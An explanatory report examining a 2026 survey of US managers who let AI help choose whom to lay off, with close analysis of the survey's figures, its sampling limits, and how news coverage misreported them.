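# The 2026 survey of US managers who let AI make layoff decisions

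## What is a layoff decision, and where can AI enter it?

In July 2026 a career site surveyed 1,000 US managers who use AI to help make decisions about their staff. 59% said they use it to help decide whom to lay off, and 43% said they have let it make a layoff decision without human review. Both figures depend on what each manager counts as a layoff decision. In a large company, a layoff passes through finance, HR, line managers and lawyers, and each decides something. The term "AI" is just as vague, since it can mean a chatbot in a browser tab or a scoring system the company bought.

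### Layoffs and firings

An employer fires someone for misconduct or poor work, and lays people off because it wants fewer of them. Careerminds' *What is a RIF?*, a guide from an outplacement firm (a company that helps dismissed workers find new jobs), ties a firing to the person and a reduction in force (RIF) to the position. Under the definitions in SHRM's *Managing Downsizing Means Layoffs*, a toolkit from an association of HR professionals, a RIF permanently eliminates jobs, a layoff may turn out to be temporary, and a furlough is a mandatory leave from which the employer expects people to return. The toolkit acknowledges that people often use the three terms interchangeably, and in everyday English "layoff" covers permanent cuts too.

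Calling a firing a layoff can be expensive for an employer. A company that labels a performance firing as a reduction in force (RIF) is in effect saying that it did not need the role, which Careerminds notes makes the job awkward to refill. *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements*, from the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, describes a worse case. An employer told a worker that he was losing his job to a "reorganization", and he signed away his right to sue in exchange for severance pay. The employer then hired a younger person to do the job. When he sued for age discrimination, the company said it had let him go because of his performance. The court held that fraud was enough to invalidate the waiver.

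Layoffs and firings for cause overlap in practice, because a company that has decided how many jobs to cut will often choose the people by performance. SHRM accepts this if the criteria are non-discriminatory and the performance problems are well documented, but warns against using a reduction in force solely to get rid of weak performers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey Data Definitions* put layoffs and firings for cause in a single category, so official statistics don't separate them. A manager who remembers using AI when "letting someone go" could mean either, though the 2026 survey asked about firings separately.

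### The steps of a mass layoff

Companies differ, but the guides that law firms and HR bodies write for employers describe much the same sequence.

A layoff decision starts with the number of positions to cut. In JazzHR's *Reduction in Force and Mass Layoffs*, a small team settles that number, along with whether to ask for volunteers first, what the layoffs may cost and when they will happen. The pressure to cut usually comes from outside that team. A consultant quoted in ITPro's *Why IT leaders need to be involved in layoff decision-making* says that finance triggers the review, HR manages the process and operations signs off the business case. At this stage, AI can forecast payroll under different scenarios or estimate how much of a department's work software could take over. AI isn't selecting anyone for layoff here, but that estimate may well change how many positions are cut.

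Then the company decides which units to cut. Lawyers call the group from which an employer chooses people to lay off the "decisional unit". Employer Law Report's *EEOC Publication Summarizes Requirements for Discrimination Waivers* (2009) explains that in a group layoff, an employer that wants workers aged 40 or over to waive age-discrimination claims must describe this unit to them in writing. Some employers assess individuals within the unit. Others lay off everyone in a position, division or department, so choosing the unit determines who leaves. In that case, an AI tool that compares job descriptions and flags two teams as duplicates could determine who loses their job without ranking individual employees.

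When an employer does choose individuals to lay off, it needs criteria. SHRM recommends combining seniority, skill and performance, and lists attitude, versatility and attendance history among the possible additions. The law firm Seyfarth's *Reclassification Guidebook* tells employers to put objective, work-related criteria first and to use seniority where ability is about equal. It suggests drawing on appraisals, productivity measures and supervisors' rankings. Foley & Lardner's *Considering a Reduction in Force?* points out that a union contract may also govern the criteria. A chatbot will propose criteria and weights if asked. Commercial HR software may come with built-in weights, which the customer may be unable to see.

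Scoring and ranking come next, and most line managers get involved at this stage. Cooley GO's *Reductions in Force in the US* advises companies to instruct managers in the criteria and have them make the selections. In the simplest version, each person gets a weighted sum. Suppose performance counts for 50%, skills for 30% and tenure for 20%, all on a scale of 1 to 5. An employee with marks of 4, 3 and 1 scores 3.1 and a colleague with 3, 3 and 5 scores 3.4, so the first employee is laid off. If the weights were 70%, 20% and 10%, the scores would be 3.5 and 3.2, and the colleague would be laid off instead. The marks are the same in both cases, so much of the decision is made when a person or an AI sets the weights.

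In practice, many people have nearly the same rating. SHRM's *Align RIFs with Anti-Discrimination Laws* quotes David Baffa, an employment lawyer, who says employers then usually need a more precise way to compare employees' skills and performance. AI has the most room to enter the decision at this stage. It can summarise three years of reviews for each employee, turn the prose into marks, break ties, rank the team, or return the finished list of names.

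Lawyers and HR then check the draft list for uneven effects on protected groups, such as older workers or women. The method in SHRM's *RIF Selections Go Wrong* is to list everyone who would be laid off under the criteria, then compare a group's share of that list with its share of the workforce or the part under review. If women were 40% of a department and 70% of the list, someone would have to find out why. In one case in the article, a store manager's selections worried the corporate HR and legal teams, so they removed the manager from the process and had the area manager and an area HR representative choose again. Several names changed and the uneven effect disappeared. Cooley GO also suggests having a lawyer review sensitive individual cases, such as a person on leave.

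Software can do this arithmetic instantly. But the comparison tests for a pattern across groups, so a list can pass even if the individual scores behind it are wrong.

An executive or a committee then signs off on the list. AI can write the supporting memo and give a reason for each name, even if nobody used that reason when choosing. This matters because Foley & Lardner tells employers to ask whether documentation from the time supports the decision. National Law Review likewise advises keeping the "selection matrices", the grids of scores behind the list.

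The last step is notice. Under the federal WARN Act, an employer with 100 or more full-time workers must generally give 60 days' written notice of a mass layoff, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Worker's Guide to Advance Notice of Closings and Layoffs*. A mass layoff means cutting 500 or more full-time jobs at one site, or 50 to 499 if they make up at least a third of the site's full-time workforce. The notice goes to the workers or their union, the state's dislocated worker unit and the head of the local government. Workers fired for cause do not get this notice. At this step, AI can work out whether the thresholds are met and draft the letters, but the list of workers to be laid off is already final.

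A manager with ten direct reports probably sees only part of the layoff process. They may have no say in the number of cuts and may never meet the lawyers, so if they report "letting AI make a layoff decision", they are likely describing scoring and ranking employees.

### The tools

General chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and produce fluent answers to users' prompts. They were not built for layoffs, but a manager can paste performance reviews into one without anyone's permission. Clabaugh (2025) reports in *Artificial intelligence could hire you. Now it could also fire you* that 53% of managers in a 2025 Resume Builder survey said they relied most on ChatGPT, 29% on Microsoft's Copilot and 16% on Google's Gemini. Employment lawyers worry about managers using AI without company approval. Brenner (2025), in *Survey of Managers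 Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks*, advises employers to restrict AI in people management to clearly defined, approved uses and to train staff in them.

HR software works from the company's own records. *Algorithms Will Make Critical Talent Decisions in the Next Recession* (Westfall, 2023) sorts it into three types by output. Descriptive tools show what has happened, such as training costs rising three years in a row. Predictive tools estimate what will happen. Prescriptive tools recommend what to do, so HR can enter performance data and the number of people to cut, and the software will suggest whom to lay off. Westfall objects that a low rating may reflect a biased manager or a lack of resources, and the algorithm cannot take that context into account.

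Much of this software was first used for gentler purposes than layoffs. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *Artificial intelligence starting to pick who gets laid off* describes systems that recommend whom to interview, hire, promote or try to keep. One common output is "flight risk", which Futurism's *Google Denies Using AI Fire Employees* explains as a prediction of how likely someone is to quit. A company that wants to keep its staff treats a high score as a reason to offer a raise, but in a layoff the same score could count against the person.

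Monitoring systems record activity such as log-ins, keystrokes, calls handled and parcels scanned per hour. Some only store the data, while others turn it into a productivity score. Researchers call software "algorithmic management" if it takes over part of a manager's work of instructing, monitoring or evaluating staff, whether or not it uses AI. Someone has to decide what to count, so the monitoring figures are less objective than they look. Brightmine's *If You're Using AI for Layoffs, Read This First* tells employers to decide, well before any layoff, how they measure good performance and whether they are comparing people in the same or similar roles.

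Data can also pass from one tool to another. HR software can store a monitoring system's hourly count, and a manager can then paste an export from that software into a chatbot.

### How much the AI decides

Knowing the tool does not tell you how much of the decision it made. That depends on what the person does with the output, and four positions cover most of the range:

- AI supplies information. It summarises the reviews, and the manager picks the names.
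- AI recommends and a person decides. It proposes names, and the manager checks them against the records and changes any that look wrong.
- A person approves without examining. The names arrive and the manager passes them on.
- AI decides alone. The list takes effect with nobody in between.

Meaningful human review requires a person who examines the AI's output and can change it before it takes effect. The third position involves a human but does not meet this standard. Recruiting News Network's *The Hidden Risks of AI-Driven Layoffs* favours AI that supports layoff decisions over AI that makes them. Most managers would probably agree, though many would have trouble saying whether AI had supported their own decisions or made them.

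In an invented example, Dana runs a team of twelve at an insurance company and has to name three people to lay off by Friday. She pastes their annual reviews into a chatbot and asks for the three weakest performers. It returns three names with a paragraph on each. She reads them, finds nothing surprising and forwards the list to HR, all in five minutes. HR checks whether the layoffs would affect some groups more than others, and a director signs the list.

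Dana could truthfully answer yes or no if a survey asked whether AI made a layoff decision with no human review. She read the names and could have changed them, and two more people handled the list after her, so she could say no. But she could also say yes, because she never went back to the performance reviews and nobody after her asked whether these were the three weakest performers. Her answer depends on whether reading a list counts as reviewing it, and on whether "the decision" means her three names or the company's final list. If the survey question doesn't specify, managers who did the same thing will give different answers.

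### AI as the reason for the cuts

Most news about "AI layoffs" covers employers cutting jobs because of AI rather than using it to choose whom to lay off. Marketplace's *Algorithms may start deciding who gets fired* (2023) distinguished chatbots that might take people's jobs from software that might choose who gets laid off. Later coverage has often confused the two.

The best-known figures on AI as a reason for job cuts come from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks the cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026 and 692,510 in the first eleven months of the year, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. They attributed 20,992 of the November cuts (28%) and 142,393 of the eleven-month total (about 21%) to AI, according to *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a German investor site's article on the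 report. The article adds that these figures cover announced cuts, not actual dismissals.

Observers disagree about how far to believe employers who give AI as the reason for layoffs. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported in October that labour data did not support the total that employers had attributed to AI by then. Gartner's *Rethinking Reductions in Force* attributes less than 1% of reductions in force in 2025 to productivity gains from AI. Critics call it "AI washing" when a company uses AI as an excuse for cuts it wanted anyway. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, gives a partial answer in CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026), which quotes him as saying that the money for individual jobs is going to AI, whether or not AI replaces the jobs themselves. If he is right, Gartner's figure and Challenger's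 count need not conflict, because a company can cut staff to pay for AI before AI has made anyone more productive.

These numbers don't measure how employers chose whom to lay off. Procter & Gamble plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026) quotes Challenger as saying that the company at least alluded to AI in explaining its cuts. That explanation doesn't indicate whether a supervisor or a program will draw up the list. Conversely, a retailer with falling sales could let software rank its entire staff, and Challenger would count the cuts under market and economic conditions.

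The reason for a layoff and the choice of whom to lay off overlap in one case. When a manager asks AI whether it could do a particular employee's job, and lays that employee off because the answer is yes, AI has both supplied the reason and picked the person.

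## What did the survey find?

ResumeTemplates.com, a career site that offers résumé templates, commissioned the survey and ran it online in July 2026 through the polling platform Pollfish. The respondents were 1,000 managers who already used AI in decisions about their staff and worked at companies with more than 500 employees. The company published the results by 31 July, when the trade news site HR Dive reported them.

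### Layoffs and unreviewed decisions

These are the main results, as shares of all 1,000 managers:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Use AI to help decide who is laid off | 59% |
| Do so often or all the time | 24% |
| Use AI to help decide who is fired | 58% |
| Have let AI make a layoff decision with no human review | 43% |
| Do so often or all the time | 17% |
| Never let AI decide a layoff on its own | 57% |
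| Believe AI can make fair, unbiased layoff decisions | 63% |
| Would override an AI layoff recommendation they disagreed with | 91% |
| Had no training or guidance on using AI ethically in HR decisions | 38% |
| Say their company did not test the AI for bias | 23% |
| Do not know whether it did | 35% |
| Have replaced a worker's job with AI | 13% |

The 17% are part of the 43%, so the remaining 26% of managers have let AI make unreviewed decisions only occasionally. All these figures count managers, and the 43% includes both those who once let a chatbot pick one name and those who do so in every round of cuts, so it can't be converted into a share of layoffs. ResumeTemplates.com published no matching figure for firings without human review.

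Managers who were more confident in the AI's layoff decisions were more likely to be among the 43% who had let it decide alone at least occasionally. The share was 80% among the very confident, 52% among the somewhat confident, 14% among the not very confident and 3% among those with no confidence at all. ResumeTemplates.com takes this to mean that managers who trust the tool are more willing to give it control. That may be right, but letting the AI decide could also lead managers to report more confidence in it, since they have a reason to say that it chose well.

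The company did not give the sizes of the four groups, so it is also unclear how many managers the 80% covers. Given the overall figure of 43%, the very confident could have made up at most about half of the sample, even if everyone else had been at 3%.

In the survey, 63% of managers said AI can make fair, unbiased layoff decisions, and 37% said it can't. Only 43% have ever let AI decide alone, so at least 20% of all respondents think it can be fair but have never let it decide a layoff alone.

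### How 91% and 43% can both be true

91% of the managers said they would override an AI recommendation they disagreed with, but 43% have let AI decide with nobody checking. Because these shares add up to 134%, at least 34% of respondents must have given both answers. That is about four in five of the managers who have let AI decide alone.

The wording of the override question explains much of the conflict. The question is about a recommendation the manager disagrees with, and a manager has to read a recommendation to disagree with it. Managers who never open the list can honestly say they would overrule a bad recommendation, even though they will never see one.

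The answers may also describe different occasions. A manager who occasionally skips the review might check every name on their own team, then approve a list for a site they have never visited without checking any. And managers may have meant different things by "review", so Dana, in the earlier example, could truthfully have given both answers.

The 43% is probably better evidence of what managers do than the 91%, because it concerns things they say they have done. The 91% is a prediction about themselves, and few people would want to predict that they'd let a colleague lose a job against their own judgement. Other data suggest that people rarely make large corrections to AI output. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), which reports a poll the research group ran with Ipsos, found that workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits and heavily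 reworked or mostly redid only 5%. Those were ordinary tasks such as analysing data, and light editing may simply mean that the output was good. Still, managers could be willing to override AI and hardly ever do it.

The remaining 9%, about 90 managers in a sample of 1,000, did not say they would override a recommendation they disagreed with. Some of them may not have the authority to do so if HR or head office sends them the layoff list, in which case reading it would not change who loses a job.

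### What managers ask the AI to weigh

ResumeTemplates.com asked which factors managers have the AI consider. The percentages below are shares of the managers who use AI for layoffs.

| Factor | Share |
|---|---|
| Performance and productivity scores | 80% |
| Attendance | 57% |
| Salary or cost | 42% |
| Whether AI could do the person's job | 34% |
| Tenure | 32% |
| Frequent sick days or medical leave | 31% |
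| Paid time off | 23% |
| Age | 14% |

Many of these criteria would be familiar to an HR department, whether or not it used AI. The survey's sponsor grouped tenure with sick leave and age under "personal traits", but tenure is one of the most conventional criteria on the list.

Sick leave and age are more worrying than the usual factors. Julia Toothacre, the sponsor's chief career strategist, singled them out because discrimination based on age, disability or protected medical leave is illegal. The 31% who have AI consider sick days or medical leave are 18% of all managers surveyed, and the 14% who have it consider age are about 8%.

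These answers don't show what the AI did with the information. One manager may have told it to mark people down for long absences. Another may have supplied ages to check whether a draft list fell too heavily on older workers, as lawyers recommend. ResumeTemplates.com nevertheless wrote in a heading that 1 in 5 managers use AI to "target" workers on sick leave. The heading rounds 18% up and implies that every manager who gave this answer used the information against those workers.

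The 31% may also be too low, because attendance records often include sick days unless someone takes them out. Some of the 57% who have AI weigh attendance may be giving the AI medical absences too, without thinking of them as a separate factor.

The 34% who have AI consider whether it could do someone's job come to 20% of all managers. The sponsor also asked more broadly about replacing roles, and 44% of managers said they had been asked to evaluate whether AI could replace one. Of that group, 75% concluded that it could and 30% replaced the role, which is how the sponsor arrived at 13% of all managers. Fewer than half of the managers who concluded that AI could replace a role acted on it. Like the other figures, the 13% is a share of managers, so it doesn't measure how many jobs were replaced or whether the people in them left the company.

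### Training, testing and legal risk

Thirty-eight percent of the managers had no training or guidance on using AI ethically in HR decisions. Asked whether their company had tested the AI for bias, 23% said it had not and 35% did not know. The "don't know" answers are weak evidence about whether the tools were tested, because HR or the software vendor may have run a test without the manager hearing about it, and a manager using a personal chatbot account may not know what testing would involve. Employers seem divided on AI, with 47% of managers saying their company encourages its use and 45% saying it does not.

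Toothacre expects discrimination and wrongful-termination claims to be the biggest risks. If managers have no training and the company can't confirm that it tested the tool for bias, she argues, "there is no way to know what it weighs", or whether the employer could defend the decision. Her warning is sensible, but the published figures don't show how many managers are in that position. The two groups, 38% and 58% of managers, add up to less than 100%, so they may not overlap at all, and at most 38% of managers could belong to both. A bias test would also address only part of her concern, because it can show that a tool selects older workers disproportionately without explaining why it selected a particular person.

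### How the coverage changed the findings

News outlets mostly copied the percentages correctly but made mistakes in describing what they measured, including which managers were surveyed. Kelly Education, a school staffing company, wrote in its 10 August briefing that a majority of managers at large companies now use AI to help make layoff decisions. The survey can't support a claim about managers in general, because everyone surveyed already used AI to help manage staff. HR Dive and the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *When Algorithms Help Decide Who Gets Fired* (2026) did say that all the respondents use AI at work, but neither mentioned that respondents already used it for decisions about their own staff. The association also wrote that managers are "increasingly" using AI this way, which a single survey can't establish.

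The 43% figure was most distorted in IBTimes UK's *AI Now Decides Who Gets Fired at Major US Firms* (2026). The article first reports that 59% of managers use AI in layoff decisions, then that "43% of those managers" had let it finalise one without human review. Taken literally, that is 43% of 59%, or about 25% of the sample, which understates the result the article calls most striking. Its last paragraph correctly gives the figure as 43% of surveyed managers. The word "finalise" also changes the meaning, because it implies that nobody checked the AI's choice afterwards, while the survey's wording leaves that open.

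The headline goes further and says AI decides who gets "fired", although the 43% figure covers only layoffs. The article omits the 57% who never let AI decide alone and the 91% who would override it.

HR Dive reported the same result more carefully but still imprecisely. It wrote that 43% "occasionally" take a hands-off approach and 17% do so often, as if these were separate groups, but with the 57% who never do, they would total 117%. It also wrote that the 57% "would never" let AI decide unsupervised, although the survey result describes what managers do now. Finally, it attributed the 80% figure to managers who were "confident" in the AI, when that figure is for managers who were very confident.

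The bias-testing result was misreported in a similar way. HR Dive reported that 58% of managers can't confirm a test, "while 23% said it was not tested", but the 23% are part of the 58%. A reader who adds them gets 81% and would conclude that only 19% of managers knew of a test, when the real figure is 42%. IBTimes UK gave the 58% correctly, though it added that the testing should have taken place before the company deployed the tool. HR Dive also reported that 75% of managers thought AI could replace a role, without making clear that this was 75% of the 44% who had been asked, or 33% of everyone surveyed.

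IBTimes UK also wrote that "another 20%" of the managers use AI for tasks that colleagues or contractors used to do, but ResumeTemplates.com reported no such result. The figure almost certainly comes from Epoch AI, which found that 20% of employed US adults had handed at least one such task to AI. Epoch AI polled 1,106 workers of all kinds from 10 to 19 July, so the figure doesn't describe managers at large companies or those who use AI for layoffs. Kelly Education covered both polls in the same briefing and reported their results separately.

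IBTimes UK also reported that the survey cited an economic forecast, with research suggesting that the job creation needed to keep unemployment stable could reach zero by 2027, followed by "negative net job growth" in 2028. The results from ResumeTemplates.com contain no such forecast. It appears to come from Oxford Economics, whose estimates Ma (2026) reported on 1 August in *The labor market could become so backward*. Oxford Economics put the breakeven rate, the number of net new jobs the economy needs each month to hold unemployment steady, at about 50,000. It expected the rate to fall to zero in 2027 and slightly below zero in 2028, because of tighter immigration policy and baby boomers retiring, while actual job growth stayed slightly positive. IBTimes UK confused the number of jobs needed with the number created, and so misreported a forecast of a shrinking labour force as one of job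 losses.

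## Whom do the 59% and the 43% describe?

They describe managers at large US companies who already use AI to help make decisions about their own staff. To take part, a manager had to meet all of these conditions:

- aged 25 or older
- household income of at least $75,000
- an associate degree (a two-year college degree) or higher
- a managerial role, with people currently reporting to them
- an employer with 501 or more staff
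- uses AI at work
- uses AI to help make decisions about the people who report to them

The income and education conditions exclude, for example, a supervisor who started as a warehouse worker and has no degree. The income condition applies to the whole household, so a shift manager earning $50,000 qualifies if a spouse earns $25,000, but not if the manager lives alone. These conditions probably skew the sample towards office jobs, where AI is more common. The polling company Gallup found that in late 2025, 66% of employees whose jobs could be done remotely used AI at work at least a few times a year, compared with 32% of other employees (Kemp, *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4*).

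ResumeTemplates.com didn't define "managerial role". The sample could run from team leaders to vice presidents, who have very different powers in a layoff.

### Why "43% of US managers" is wrong

The condition about using AI in staff decisions most undermines the popular version of the result. A manager who never uses AI to manage people can hardly have let it choose whom to lay off. Almost everyone excluded by this condition would therefore have answered no to both layoff questions, so leaving them out raises both percentages. The age and education conditions are less of a concern because they could have raised or lowered the percentages.

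Suppose 60 of a company's 100 managers use AI in decisions about their staff, and 26 of those 60 have let it decide a layoff alone. A pollster who questions only the 60 gets 43%, but would get 26% by questioning all 100.

Many real managers would not have qualified for the survey. According to Kemp, 55% of US managers used AI at work at least a few times a year in late 2025, so about 45% would have failed the AI-use condition. Among leaders, whom Gallup counts separately, 69% used it that often. Regular use is less common. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* (2026) reports that 36% of managers and 51% of leaders used AI at least a few times a week in the second quarter of 2026. ResumeTemplates.com did not say how much use it required, so managers who used AI only a few times a year may have qualified along with daily users.

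### The base of the 43%

ResumeTemplates.com did not explicitly say which group within the sample the 43% is a share of, so the figure can be read in two ways.

The 43% could refer to all 1,000 respondents, which would be 430 people. It could also refer only to the 590 who use AI to help decide layoffs, which would be about 254 people, or 25% of the sample. The wording in IBTimes UK implies the second reading.

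The 59% and the 43% are much more likely to describe everyone surveyed than a subgroup, because the company carefully labeled its other subgroup figures. It said the answers about which factors AI weighs came from managers who use AI for layoffs, and it converted two of those figures into shares of everyone surveyed: sick days or medical leave (0.31 × 0.59 = 0.18) and whether AI could do the job (0.34 × 0.59 = 0.20). It would be odd to do this for two secondary results but not for a main finding. This is an inference from how the company wrote up its results, and a published table would settle the question.

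If the 43% is a share of the whole sample, those managers should all be among the 59% who use AI for layoffs, since letting AI make a layoff decision is one way of using it. About 73% of the managers who use AI for layoffs would then have let it decide at least one layoff without human review.

It also changes the meaning of the 57% who never let AI decide alone, a group ResumeTemplates.com described as a slim majority who "still hold the line". Of those 570 managers, 410 would be people who don't use AI for layoffs, and only 160 would be people who do and always keep a person in the decision.

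These numbers depend on respondents having answered consistently. The published totals show only that at least 20 managers gave both answers, since 430 and 590 add up to 1,020 and the survey had 1,000 respondents. A manager who said that AI had decided a layoff alone, but also that they don't use AI to help decide layoffs, may have misread a question or clicked through without thinking. ResumeTemplates.com could show how many managers contradicted themselves this way by publishing how many gave each combination of answers.

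The table shows which group each main figure is a percentage of, assuming the 43% is a share of the whole sample. The head counts are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

| Result | Base | Managers | Share of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% use AI to help decide layoffs | Everyone surveyed | 590 | 59% |
| 43% have let AI decide one with no human review | Everyone surveyed (probably) | 430 | 43% |
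| 80% have AI weigh performance and productivity | The 590 who use AI for layoffs | 472 | 47% |
| 57% have it weigh attendance | The same 590 | 336 | 34% |
| 42% have it weigh salary or cost | The same 590 | 248 | 25% |
| 31% have it weigh sick days or medical leave | The same 590 | 183 | 18% |
| 14% have it weigh age | The same 590 | 83 | 8% |
| 44% were asked whether AI could replace a role | Everyone surveyed | 440 | 44% |
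| 75% concluded that it could | The 440 who were asked | 330 | 33% |
| 30% replaced the role | The 440 who were asked | 132 | 13% |

The company's wording allows two readings of the last row. If the 30% were a share of the managers who had concluded that AI could do the job, the result would be about 10% of the sample (0.44 × 0.75 × 0.30). The company reported 13%, which follows only if the 30% is a share of everyone asked (0.44 × 0.30).

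### A rough estimate for all managers

To turn the survey's figures into shares of all managers, you need to know how many managers use AI in decisions about their staff. A June 2025 survey by Resume Builder, another career site, found that 65% of managers used AI at work and that 94% of those used it for decisions about their direct reports, which gives a starting estimate of 61% of managers.

If the other 39% never use AI for layoffs, about 36% of all managers use AI to help decide layoffs (0.59 × 0.61) and about 26% have let it decide one without human review (0.43 × 0.61). If the 43% is instead a share of the 590, the second estimate drops to about 16%.

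These estimates are only illustrative, because the surveys were a year apart and the 2025 survey covered companies with more than 11 employees, while the 2026 survey covered those with more than 500. Larger companies may give managers more AI tools, but they may also have stricter rules about using them, so it isn't clear which way the difference in size would move the result. Both surveys were limited to people who were at least 25, had a degree and lived in a household with an income of $75,000 or more, so "all managers" here means all managers who meet those conditions.

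The passage of a year may matter less than it seems for the share of people who use AI at all. In late 2025, 49% of US workers told Gallup that they never used AI in their role. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 53% used it at least a few times a year in August 2026, so total use had barely grown. Frequent use among managers rose more, from 30% in late 2025 to 36% by the second quarter of 2026. Neither trend shows how many managers began using AI for decisions about their staff.

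Gallup's random samples provide a check on the 65%, and they put the figure for managers at 55%. The estimates then fall to about 31% and 22%, still assuming that 94% of AI users apply it to staff decisions. The 94% is the less reliable of the two inputs, and Gallup has no equivalent for it here. If only half of the managers who use AI at work used it for staff decisions, with the 55% unchanged, the estimates would be about 16% and 12%.

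So the estimate for unreviewed decisions ranges from 12% to 26% of the whole sample, depending on inputs the 2026 survey did not supply. ResumeTemplates.com or Pollfish might be able to narrow that range. If Pollfish used screening questions to find managers who use AI in staff decisions, it could count how many otherwise eligible managers said they don't use it. That count would cover the same year and company size as the survey, though it would be wrong if people said yes just to get into the survey.

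### What ResumeTemplates.com did not publish

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters, amended its ethics code a month before the survey. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) lists what researchers should disclose when they release results. ResumeTemplates.com met part of that standard by naming itself as the sponsor and Pollfish as the platform, giving the sample size, the month and the conditions for taking part, and noting that the answers were self-reported.

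The most serious omission is the wording of the questions, which AAPOR wants published exactly, along with the response options. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell whether the survey defined "human review" or "layoff decision", or whether it asked managers about their own choices or their company's. The phrase "at least occasionally" suggests a scale running from never to all the time, but the company did not publish one.

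The company also didn't say how many respondents had ever helped choose someone to lay off. Any manager with direct reports qualified for the survey, and many managers go years without a layoff. In *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, James and Pendell (2026) report that about 21% of US employees, and 17% of those at for-profit companies, told Gallup in the first quarter of 2026 that their employer was reducing its workforce. Those figures cover only one quarter, and more managers will have been through a layoff at some point in their careers, especially at large companies.

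Of the 1,000 managers, 590 said they use AI to help decide layoffs. Taken literally, this means at least 590 had taken part in layoffs. If no others had, every manager with layoff experience would be using AI for it, which is hard to believe. Either well over 590 had that experience, or some managers answered according to what they would do if they faced a layoff.

The missing number affects the 43% as well. The 43% and the 57% add up to 100%, so the published result has no separate category for managers who have never faced a layoff. If those managers answered truthfully, they said they never let AI decide one and were counted in the 57%. If 800 of the respondents had handled layoffs, the 430 who let AI decide would be 54% of them. The survey could therefore understate how common the practice is among managers who lay people off, while greatly overstating it for managers in general.

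The company also did not mention weighting, which means counting some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population. AAPOR asks researchers to describe their weights or state that they used none. Gallup, by contrast, says it adjusts its employee samples to match national figures for gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region.

The mix of industries in the sample could affect the results considerably, but ResumeTemplates.com published no breakdown by industry. Gallup found that 44% of technology employees used AI daily in August 2026, compared with 29% in finance and between 8% and 17% in seven other industries. Technology managers could answer quite differently from hospital or retail managers, even if all of them already used AI to manage staff.

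Full tables would resolve several of these questions by showing the base of every percentage, the number of managers at each level of confidence in AI, and any answers ResumeTemplates.com left out. It seems to have left some out, since the yes and no answers on whether managers' companies encourage AI use add up to only 92%. The other 8% may have answered "don't know", but ResumeTemplates.com didn't say.

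AAPOR also calls for details of any payment to respondents, any quotas, and the checks used to catch careless or fake answers. ResumeTemplates.com gave none of these, so an outsider can't tell whether the survey was badly run.

### Why a margin of error does not apply

News reports on polls of 1,000 people often give a margin of error of plus or minus 3 percentage points. The usual formula is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave a particular answer and n is the number of respondents. For 43% of 1,000 people, the margin is 3.1 points, so a reader might conclude that the true figure lies between about 40% and 46%.

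That conclusion would be sound only for a random sample. The formula measures how much a result would vary by chance if a pollster kept drawing new samples from the same population. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) says that the margin applies only when everyone in the population has a known, non-zero chance of being included, and not to opt-in online surveys.

Pollfish's respondents are an opt-in sample, meaning they chose to take part. Nobody knows what chance a particular manager had of being among the 1,000, and some had none because they never saw the survey. If people who take such surveys are keener on AI than other managers, a second survey of the same kind, even one of 10,000 managers, could find 43% again and be just as inaccurate.

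ResumeTemplates.com was right not to publish a margin of error. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026), a talk to pollsters, quotes AAPOR's view that reporting one for an opt-in sample "is misleading". Some pollsters instead give a "credibility interval", which also looks like a plus-or-minus figure but comes from a statistical model. AAPOR urges caution with these intervals because the model's assumptions may be hard to check. Under AAPOR's 2026 code, researchers who publish no such measure should still say that the sample was not random and explain how that limits the conclusions, but ResumeTemplates.com did neither.

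Even with a random sample, some results would have been less certain than the headline figures. The margin of error would have been about 4 points for the 590 managers who use AI for layoffs and nearly 5 for the 440 who were asked whether AI could replace a role. The sample would also have represented only managers who qualified for the survey, so "43% of US managers" would still have been wrong.

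## How reliable is a paid online survey of managers?

The survey is good evidence that some managers let AI make layoff decisions, but weak evidence of how many do. People answer such surveys for a reward, and some lie about who they are to get it. Independent tests found most Pollfish respondents attentive, but those tests didn't involve finding a group as narrow as managers who use AI on their own staff.

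### How Pollfish finds respondents

Pollfish belongs to Prodege, a company that runs online reward communities. Prodege's *How the Pollfish Methodology works* describes two sources of respondents. The first is the reward communities, whose members earn points they can exchange for gift cards, discounts or donations to charity. The second is hundreds of apps and websites, including games, news and shopping sites, so a manager might take the survey while playing a phone game. These apps and sites offer rewards such as in-game bonuses or premium content.

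Prodege calls this convenience sampling, which means surveying whoever is easy to reach. It also says the mix of sources makes the respondents more representative. A wider mix probably brings in more kinds of people, but the sample is still opt-in.

In a probability sample, the pollster picks names or addresses at random from a list that covers the whole population. Pew Research Center recruits its panel by writing to randomly chosen home addresses. People can refuse, but they can't sign themselves up or open several accounts. Pollsters can also interview managers by telephone, as the OECD did. Because so few people qualify for this survey, either method would mean contacting a very large number to find 1,000 who do.

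### Pew's tests of opt-in surveys

Opt-in surveys attract bogus respondents, who answer without regard to the truth to collect the reward. Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020) measured the problem for Pew in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, using more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources. Three were opt-in panels, one was a crowdsourcing site where people do small paid tasks, and two were panels recruited from random addresses. The researchers counted people as bogus if they took the survey more than once, said they lived outside the US, repeatedly gave written answers that didn't match the question, or approved of everything.

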